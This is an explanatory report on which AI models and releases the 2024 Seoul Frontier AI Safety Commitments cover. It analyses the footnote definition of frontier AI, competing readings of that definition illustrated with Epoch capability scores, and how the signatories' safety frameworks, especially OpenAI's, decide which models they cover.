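# Which AI models and releases the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover

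## What did the companies sign, and where does the text say what it covers?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI developers about how they build and release their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Each signatory promised to assess its models for severe risks, to state in advance what level of risk it would find intolerable, and to hold a model back if it could not keep the risk below that level. The promises apply only to "frontier" models, so their coverage depends on what that word means.

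Sixteen companies initially agreed to the commitments, and the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists them. Ten are North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver are South Korean, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 are from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI is French, and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. The government added four more companies on 7 February 2025, when it last updated the official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), these were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Because the twenty signatories include Nvidia, which mainly designs chips,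 a signature is not evidence that a company has a frontier model.

The sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024, according to a UK government press release published the next day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Some press reports get the date wrong. For example, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) puts the summit in February 2024.

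The Commitments are also easy to confuse with other agreements. Two of these were between governments. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to a Seoul Declaration on 21 May, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and ministers from a wider group issued their own statement the next day. Fourteen companies, including Google, IBM, Naver and Samsung, also signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May, as reported in TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*. Later pledges have similar names. The Indian government announced "frontier AI commitments" in New Delhi in February 2026, and TIME noted that these made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments on AI risk. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's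 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The signatories themselves call the Seoul Commitments voluntary, and no jurisdiction enforces them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges this lack of enforcement, though it accuses Google of a breach. Some who welcomed the Commitments in 2024 expected law to follow. In the UK government press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of 4 September 2026 from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient.

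### Some vocabulary

A *model* is the trained network, in effect a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A *system* is a model together with whatever makes it usable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that has run OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The Commitments nearly always pair the two words, so a company gains little by arguing that it released only a system.

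*Deployment* means making a model available for use. The signatories used the word "deploy" throughout the Commitments but did not define it. In a safety statement from the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI (2024) mentioned two of its own channels, the ChatGPT product and an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model.

OpenAI delivers these models as services and so controls access to them. The developer of an *open-weight* model instead publishes the weights, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 3 is an example, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited it in his statement for the Seoul press release.

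A *model card*, or system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, by Nolan's account, and appeared three weeks after the public could use the model. A *safety framework* covers the company's practice as a whole: how it assesses severe risks, where it sets its thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI adopted an early one, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. OpenAI said in May 2024 that under this framework it would not release a new model that crossed the "Medium" risk threshold until safeguards had brought the score back to Medium.

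### From the opening pledge to promise VIII

The text begins with a general pledge by the signatories to develop and deploy their frontier models and systems responsibly, and to demonstrate that they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit. France hosted that summit in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies, all signatories, had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly.

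A paragraph on "current best practices" comes next. It contains eight items. Signatories affirm that they will:

- red-team their frontier models, which means having people attack a model in order to find its weaknesses;
- work toward sharing information;
- invest in protecting unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders;
- give third parties an incentive to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
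- publicly report what a model or system can do, where its limits lie and which uses suit it;
- give priority to research on the risks of frontier AI to society;
- apply frontier AI to the world's greatest challenges.

The item on public reporting has since caused the most trouble. The phrase "model card" appears nowhere in the Commitments, and this item is the closest they come to a duty to publish one. But it is not one of the numbered promises, and it has no deadline.

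The eight numbered promises follow, under three headings that the signatories call outcomes. Outcome 1 concerns managing risk, Outcome 2 accountability and Outcome 3 transparency. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. In one line each:

| Promise | Outcome | What the signatory will do |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their lifecycle, including before deployment |
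| II | 1 | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has breached them |
| III | 1 | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds |
| IV | 1 | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy that model |
| V | 1 | Keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV |
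| VI | 2 | Adhere to I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
| VII | 3 | Be open with the public about how it implements I to VI, with exceptions for risk and for sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | 3 | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

The promises differ a good deal in strength. Under promise IV, a company may have to abandon a model. Promise VIII is much weaker, because it includes the words "if at all", so a company can keep it by announcing that no outsider takes part. Promise I is the most specific about timing, but it qualifies the part about training with "as appropriate".

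### The footnote

The signatories used a footnote, rather than any of these paragraphs, to specify which models their promises cover. In the copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the footnote is attached to the first use of "frontier AI models and systems", in the opening pledge. In it, the signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They add that all mentions of AI models or systems in the Commitments "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

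The limiting sentence after the definition in the footnote matters at least as much as the definition itself, because it applies the definition to every promise. The promises are worded inconsistently. Promise I concerns "frontier models or systems", but promise II, on thresholds, concerns "a model or system", promise VIII concerns "their AI models and systems", and the best practice on public reporting also omits the word "frontier". Without the limiting sentence, one could reasonably argue that signatories had promised to assess only their frontier models but to report on everything they released.

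Coverage is therefore all or nothing, and a signatory has no duty under any of the eight promises for a model outside the definition, however many people use it. It could release a specialised translation model to a hundred million users with no obligations under the Commitments, though its own framework or the law might well impose some. A few of the best practices, such as helping users to recognise AI-generated images, mention no model or system, so the limiting sentence does not strictly apply to them, and a reader could argue that they cover lesser models. This argument seems weak, because the signatories introduced all eight best practices as "related to frontier AI safety". In any case, the disputes so far have been about assessment and reporting.

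Similar scope clauses existed before 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) limited promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company had already produced. The Seoul footnote uses "the most advanced models" as its yardstick but doesn't specify whose models those are.

### Coverage and trigger

Accusations that a signatory broke its commitments over a particular release usually raise two questions, which public argument tends to confuse. The coverage question is whether the model is frontier AI as the footnote defines it. The trigger question is whether an event, such as a training run, preview, update or full launch, creates a duty. The trigger question arises only if the model is covered, and the answer depends on which promise applies to the event. A frontier model halfway through training is covered, and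 promise I calls for a risk assessment at that stage "as appropriate", but nobody would expect a published model card yet.

Two disputes from the spring of 2025 show the difference between asking whether a model is covered and asking whether its release triggers the commitments. When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, it claimed to beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", so the model's place at the frontier was hardly in doubt. According to PauseAI, Google's reason for publishing no model card was that the release was "experimental", which is an argument about the trigger. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model". The release was not at issue in that case, so the dispute was only about coverage.

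### Who decides?

The Commitments include no list of covered models, no arbiter, and no procedure for disagreements between a company and its critics. In practice, each signatory makes the first judgement about its own models, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

The provisions closest to oversight do not fill the gap. Promise VI covers only internal accountability. Under promise VII, companies should share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, but sharing information does not commit them to accept a ruling. The home government also differs by company. A separate footnote defines it as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for Google, France for Mistral and China for Zhipu. Britain and Korea announced the Commitments, but the text gives neither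 a special role in applying them.

In the footnote on thresholds, the signatories added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They added no such requirement to the definition of frontier AI. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, predicted in the UK government press release that the Commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But nobody is bound by the public's judgment of whether a model was covered.

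The British government could have judged whether companies were keeping the Seoul commitments, but it has not. Three written questions in Parliament in the summer of 2025 were about the commitments. One, from 24 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance. Another, from 2 July, was how he had assessed Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third was what he was doing to help ensure that signatories in general complied. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, gave almost the same reply each time. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had ongoing discussions with the major developers. In her answer on Gemini 2.5 Pro, she did not say whether Google had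 complied or whether the model's March release had triggered a duty.

In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking the Commitments. Nolan reports that one of their requests was for Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible.

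## What does "frontier AI" mean in the text?

Because there is no arbiter, the wording of the footnote matters a great deal. Its definition contains a test of breadth ("general-purpose", "a wide variety of tasks") and a test of capability ("highly capable", "match or exceed"). Breadth is usually easy to judge, but capability is much harder because the signatories did not specify whose models to compare against, at what date, on which capabilities, or how close a model must come to count as a match.

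### Two definitions from 2023

The Seoul definition appears to come from one the UK government used seven months earlier. The government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Seoul signatories added "or systems", changed "today's" to "the", and kept the rest word for word. The discussion paper carried a disclaimer that it was not government policy, but the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) calls the definition "the government's chosen definition".

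The promises the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 used a different standard. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than any model yet released. The released models it listed were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, with DALL-E 2 for image generation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), interpreted the promises as binding only the next generation of models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4 would not be covered. By September the White House had replaced the industry's frontier with the standard mentioned earlier, the company's own best model.

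| Text | What a model is compared with | Is drawing level enough? | What can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | The most powerful models any company has released | No | Generative models, including image generators |
| White House, September 2023 | The same company's best model so far | No | Generative models |
| UK government, October 2023 | "Today's most advanced models" | Yes | General-purpose models |
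| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | "The most advanced models" | Yes | General-purpose models or systems |

The eight "current best practices" in the Seoul text's preamble are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and often in the same words, so the drafters almost certainly had the White House list in front of them. They left out its scope clause, so they probably chose the British definition on purpose.

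### General-purpose models, and what they exclude

The UK government gave examples of models its definition excluded: AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts protein shapes) and DALL·E 3 (which makes pictures). All are powerful, but none can do as many kinds of task as the language model behind a chatbot. A specialised biology model therefore also falls outside the Seoul Commitments, even if it is the best in the world at its task and more dangerous than any chatbot.

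In 2023, the British government's diagram of the summit's scope included frontier AI and a separate category, "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities", with models for bioengineering as the example. The Seoul signatories adopted the definition of frontier AI but not the second category.

The definition depends on what a model "can perform", so marketing should make no difference. OpenAI sells GPT-5.3 Codex for programming, but it also does well on general tests. It scores 155.85 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number. That is two points more than GPT-5.2, the general model OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. The underlying technology doesn't matter either. The UK government expected most frontier AI to consist of large language models but expressly allowed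 for other kinds. It is unclear how many tasks make "a wide variety", which could make it hard to classify a general model that a company had trained so heavily for one profession that it lost most of its other skills.

"Highly capable" adds little to the definition, because a model that matches the best in the world is already highly capable.

### Models or systems

The British definition covered only models. The signatories added systems, which brought in products whose abilities come partly from the software around the model. The UK government's paper describes one kind of such software, a *scaffold*, which asks a model to plan a task and then gives it tools, such as a web browser, to carry out each step. AutoGPT, an early example, put GPT-4 inside a scaffold and could attempt tasks that GPT-4 alone could not. Improvements of this kind need little computing power, so many developers can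 make them.

An older model with good tools could thus become part of a frontier system even if the model on its own had fallen behind. The definition makes this fairly easy because the signatories added "or systems" to what they were defining but kept "the most advanced models" as the standard for comparison. On a literal reading, a system with a browser and a code editor has to match only what the best models can do without those tools. This was probably a drafting accident, but if it was deliberate, it widens coverage a good deal.

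### What counts as a match?

The phrase "match or exceed" closes the gap that CNAS found in the White House text, because a model that only equals the most advanced ones now counts. But two models rarely have exactly the same score, and nobody can measure capability precisely enough to tell when they are equal. Epoch, for example, gives GPT-5 a score of 150.00, with a confidence interval from 147.33 to 156.34. A workable definition of "match" therefore needs a tolerance, and the signatories did not set one.

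The Seoul Commitments also refer to "the capabilities", in the plural, without saying whether a model must match all of them. If it must, the definition may cover nothing, because the leading models have different strengths and the one that ranks first overall may rank second in mathematics. If matching one capability is enough, the definition covers almost every general-purpose model, because a great many models score close to 100 per cent on easy tests.

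The sensible meaning lies between these, and is probably that a model must match the leaders overall. The White House used the word "overall" in both its versions. But an overall comparison can hide a danger in one area. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities, and explains that a model with a general score of 155 may perform in mathematics like one with a general score of 160. Similarly, a general-purpose model could be as good at hacking as any other model and still rank well below the leaders overall. There is a good argument that a document about severe risks should cover such a model, and the plural "capabilities" allows that reading.

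### Whose models, and at what date?

"The most advanced models" most naturally means the most advanced in the world. The phrase has no possessive, and the British wording it came from, "today's most advanced models", cannot refer to one company's products. If the commitments were meant to compare a model with the company's own best, they could have used the White House's existing wording for that.

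Comparing each company's new model with its own previous best would give every signatory something to apply its promises to, but it could also exempt a stronger model while covering a weaker one. Twenty companies made promises about "their frontier AI models", and many of them have probably never had a model level with the world's best. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. Epoch gives Opus 4.1 a score of 144.34 and GPT-5 mini 145.83. An own-model test would cover Opus 4.1 because Anthropic had made nothing better, but it would exempt GPT-5 mini, the stronger of the two, because OpenAI had.

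Unlike the White House in July 2023, the signatories also did not limit the comparison to released models. If a company does not release its best model, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has matched it. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives no general score for it.

As for the date, the word "today's" disappeared between the British text and the Seoul one, and three answers are possible:

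- **The day of signing.** Every model at least as good as the best of May 2024 would be frontier for ever. On Epoch's figures no model then available scored as high as 130. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, came out less than a year later and scores 130.85. Hardly anybody could have intended this.
- **The day of release.** A company compares its model once, and a model that qualifies stays covered for as long as it is in use.
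- **Every day.** A model qualifies only while it keeps up, and drops out once rivals have overtaken it.

The present tense of "match or exceed" supports comparing a model with the most advanced models at any given time. Promise I supports making the comparison on the day of release, because the signatories undertook to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which would be an odd phrase if most models stopped counting as frontier AI within months. Promise I also makes the narrowest readings of "frontier AI" impractical, because a company that wants to assess a model before training it has to guess whether it will match rival models that do not exist yet.

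### The narrow and the broad reading

Most of these open points depend on which of two readings is used. On the *narrow reading*, a model is frontier only if it matches the best in the world at the time. On the *broad reading*, any general-purpose model close to the best is frontier.

The narrow reading follows the wording of the definition, which does not include "close to". It also fits part of the British usage of 2023. The summit diagram put "sub-frontier foundation models" out of scope, so the government clearly thought that a model could be broad and capable without being frontier, and its annex predicted that open-source models would improve "behind the Frontier". The reading also makes practical sense, because if testers are scarce, they should work on the models most likely to have unexpected capabilities. Nobody has had time to study the newest abilities, and users often discover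 capabilities that testing before release missed. If a model only equals last year's best, people have already had a year to observe the risks it poses.

A definition that moves with the frontier also stays current. Both readings do this equally well, so it does not help to choose between them. If the signatories had used a fixed model as the yardstick, as the White House did with GPT-4, the definition would soon have covered nearly every new model. GPT-4 scores 125.82 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in a family released two and a half years later, scores 140.85. Laws that set a fixed amount of computing power have a similar weakness.

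The best evidence for the broad reading is that the British government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples alongside its definition. These models came from three rival companies and were not equally good. Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, scores 119.36 on Epoch's index, six and a half points behind GPT-4. The White House also included Claude 2 among the models that made up "the current industry frontier". Epoch calculated these scores years later and their confidence intervals overlap, so officials in 2023 may have thought the models were closer than they were. Still, they did not limit the frontier to the single best model.

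The other argument concerns risk. A model that can help someone attack a power grid in August can still do so in February, whatever a competitor has released since. If the definition were read narrowly and applied day by day, the competitor's release would end the duties of the model's developer even though the model had not changed.

The broad reading seems better on this evidence. It fits the examples, allows for the limits of measurement, and suits the document's purpose. Its weakness is that it needs a numerical threshold for "close", which the signatories didn't give.

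### How long does a model stay covered?

The missing number matters most if the comparison runs continuously. Suppose a model counts as frontier while it is within *m* points of the leader on some capability index, and the leading score rises by *r* points a year. A model that starts level with the leader is *r* × *t* / 12 points behind after *t* months. The gap reaches *m* after

12 × *m* / *r* months.

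With *m* = 5 and *r* = 15, that is four months. A model that starts *d* points behind stays covered for 12 × (*m* − *d*) / *r* months.

Both figures are plausible. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. So a model five points behind the leader could complete tasks about half as long as the leader could. The top score rose from 150.00 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.29 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of 16 points a year.

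The table uses Epoch's dated scores to show how long each of four models that led the index stayed within five points of the top score.

| Model | Release | Score | Days in the lead | First to pull more than 5 points ahead | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.82 | 352 | o1-mini (136.56) | 548 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 84 | o1-mini (136.56) | 84 |
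| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.56 | 96 | o1 (142.74) | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55) | 182 |

None of the models' times in scope is very close to four months, or about 122 days. The formula assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it moves in jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini each lost the lead to a model more than six points better, so a five-point margin gave them no extra time. GPT-5 was only 3.4 points behind the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, after four months, and the gap was still within the margin when GPT-5.2 Pro widened it to 4.7 points in December. GPT-5 would have stayed in scope for six months, until 5 February 2026.

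GPT-4 lasted eighteen months because the top score was rising more slowly then. It rose by only 4.2 points between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.3 a year, and at that pace the formula also gives eighteen months. The companies signed the Commitments in May 2024, near the end of this period. One model had recently led for almost a year, so a definition tied to the leading models would have looked much more stable than it turned out to be.

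The lead has changed hands quickly since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. In *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then to June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The strictest form of the narrow reading allows no margin and updates the comparison as new models come out. Under it, a typical leader would count as frontier for about seven weeks, and a model that never led would not count.

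A model that starts slightly behind the leader can quickly fall outside even a five-point margin. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 with a score of 155.07, less than a point behind GPT-5.3 Codex. Nine weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2 points behind. With an eight-point margin, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have been in scope at the end of June. Meta's Muse Spark, 6.7 points behind the leader, would also have been in scope, but Zhipu's GLM-5.2, 8.6 points behind, would not. All three companies are signatories, and whether these models were frontier in June depends on the size of the margin, which no one has set.

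Points do not convert reliably into months. In an analysis of 2026 data, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points on average, and by four months. With *r* = 15, the formula gives more than six months for an eight-point gap.

### Who measures?

The signatories did not adopt Epoch's index or any other, so a company can use its own tests, which outsiders may be unable to repeat, and a critic can choose a public ranking that supports their accusation. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score poorly on its index despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch also ranks models by their central estimates, without requiring a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 152.30 to 163.09 and overlaps with that of GPT-5,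 so it is not certain that GPT-5 had fallen five points behind in February 2026.

Epoch recalculates all its scores as it adds new models and tests, which can change which model the others are measured against. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's July table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads again, 161.29 to 161.00.

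## Which of their own models do the signatories treat as frontier?

Each signatory makes the first judgement about which of its models are frontier, and its safety framework is the most likely place to find that judgement in writing. A framework needs an *entry test*, a rule for deciding which models go through its assessments. A model that fails its developer's entry test can still be frontier AI under the Commitments, because the test doesn't change the definition in the Seoul footnote. But the companies agreed to a loose definition, so how they sort their own models is some evidence of what they took it to mean.

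### The twelve published frameworks

METR dates the first framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and by December 2025 it had counted twelve. It found *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or to stop, in nine of them. The companies use different words to describe the models their thresholds cover. The table gives those words as METR quotes them, except for OpenAI's, which come from the scope clause of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table also lists the dangers each company names. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

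| Company | Framework in December 2025 | Models to which the thresholds apply | Dangers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A model that "has become sufficiently advanced" | CBRN, automated AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
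| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | "frontier AI models or systems" | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | "a frontier AI" | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | "a model" | CBRN, cyber operations, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | "an Amazon frontier model" | CBRN, cyber operations, automated AI research |
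| xAI | Risk Management Framework | "its AI models" | Malicious use, loss of control |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | "an AI model" | Biological, cybersecurity |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | "frontier coding models" | Cyber, AI research, autonomous replication, possibly biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No thresholds | Loss of control, misuse |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No thresholds | Malicious use, harmful outputs |
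| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No thresholds | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, large-scale discrimination |

Google DeepMind uses the same phrase as the Seoul footnote, "frontier AI models or systems". The company may well have had the Commitments in mind, though using the phrase doesn't mean it adopted the definition. Microsoft, G42 and xAI refer only to models. Out of context, that would cover every model they make, even one that transcribes speech. The Seoul promises are worded just as broadly, but a sentence in the footnote limits their scope. Microsoft and G42 probably meant a smaller class, because they put "frontier" in their titles, which xAI did not do.

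Amazon's phrase "an Amazon frontier model" could mean a model made by Amazon that is level with the best in the world, or simply the best model Amazon has. The first meaning might not cover any models from a company some way behind the leaders, whereas the second would always cover at least one. But the second could exempt a strong model only because Amazon had a stronger one, which is a flaw in any test that compares a company's models only with each other.

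NVIDIA sets no thresholds and assigns each model a risk category based on its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The Commitments' footnote definition of frontier AI is based only on what a model can do. If NVIDIA sold a general-purpose model solely for designing chips, that purpose would affect NVIDIA's own assessment but not whether the Commitments cover the model.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities

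A company that relies on capability thresholds focuses less on a model's general rank than on whether the model could do something on the company's list of dangerous capabilities. A cyber threshold can therefore cover a model that the Seoul definition may miss because it ranks low overall, even though it is exceptionally good at hacking. But the thresholds could miss a world-leading model that is dangerous in a way the company hasn't listed.

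Meta's list has two entries, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. If a successor to Llama 3 could do the work of an AI research team, that ability alone would not bring it near either threshold. The same model would concern Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, which all list automated AI research in some form. Meta also bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so whether a model meets them depends partly on what attackers could already do without it.

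Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents for SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most gave no reason for their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying what they left out. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover unlisted kinds of risk. This last result is the most worrying for an entry test based on a list of risks, because a model could pass with a new kind of danger that no one at the company had to look for.

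Cohere does explain why it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, it says it considers the research on them methodologically immature. G42 includes biological design tools, which the Commitments leave out. These are specialised models for work such as designing proteins, and in a passage that METR quotes, G42 says it is critical to develop measures for them.

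### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to a new or updated deployment when it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks that would follow. A Safeguards Report describes OpenAI's protections against a particular danger and the evidence that they work.

The thresholds have two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do the whole engineering job with laboratory equipment and no human help. Since the entry test requires only a plausible chance of reaching such a level, it will include some models that turn out to be harmless. This is sensible because nobody can be sure which models are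 harmless before testing them.

OpenAI then gives four examples of what is covered:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks with some independence, that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company;
- an existing model after a significant change in the conditions of its deployment;
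- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The first example doesn't fit the general test very well. Suppose OpenAI builds a successor to o3 that is no more dangerous than o3, and an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. The general test would exclude the successor, but the example would include it, because it is a frontier model and the example covers "every" one that OpenAI plans to release. The example probably prevails, since it is more specific and OpenAI offers it as a case that the test covers. Coverage then depends on the word "frontier", which the clause doesn't define. OpenAI names only o1 and o3, and elsewhere describes o3 as a generational improvement on o1. Neither detail establishes how far below OpenAI's most capable model the class extends.

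When coverage is unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders, makes the final decision. The Commitments have no such arbiter. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. Outsiders have no such right, so if the group decided a model was not covered, the public might learn of it only from the absence of a report.

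This entry test doesn't depend on what competitors release. OpenAI measures the High threshold in biology against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model therefore can't drop out of the Preparedness Framework merely by falling behind its rivals, as it could under the narrow reading of the Seoul definition if that reading were applied day by day. A rival's release can affect OpenAI's safeguards for a model, though the model remains covered. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided among other things that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the other developer.

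OpenAI promises to report publicly on fewer models than it promises to test. It says it will publish its results for "major deployments", but does not explain what makes a deployment major. The Seoul item on public reporting does not have this limit, so it would still cover a frontier model with a minor release.

The general test also excludes a model whose only unusual strength is persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The framework would cover such a model only if OpenAI counted it as a frontier model.

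This may soon change. When OpenAI issued this version of its framework, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the text before it did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August 2026 that a revision was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

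### OpenAI's second definition

OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It has a different test for which models it covers, and it describes how the company meets its obligations under new laws in California and the European Union. Microsoft's safety framework has the same title but is unrelated.

OpenAI's document covers "frontier models" as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines them, and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework, by contrast, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", meaning set amounts of computation used in training.

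| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability | Meeting the Californian or European legal definition |
| Use inside the company only | Covers significant agents that advance the frontier | Covers "some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
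| Dangers | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

A model could fall under only one of OpenAI's two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI made a small successor to o3 with too little computation to meet either legal definition, and it proved unexpectedly good at finding security flaws, only the Preparedness Framework would cover it. This is realistic, because OpenAI wrote in that framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training." Conversely, a model trained with enormous computation might have no plausible chance of reaching a High threshold. It would still meet the legal test, but the Preparedness Framework would cover it only if OpenAI considered it a frontier model.

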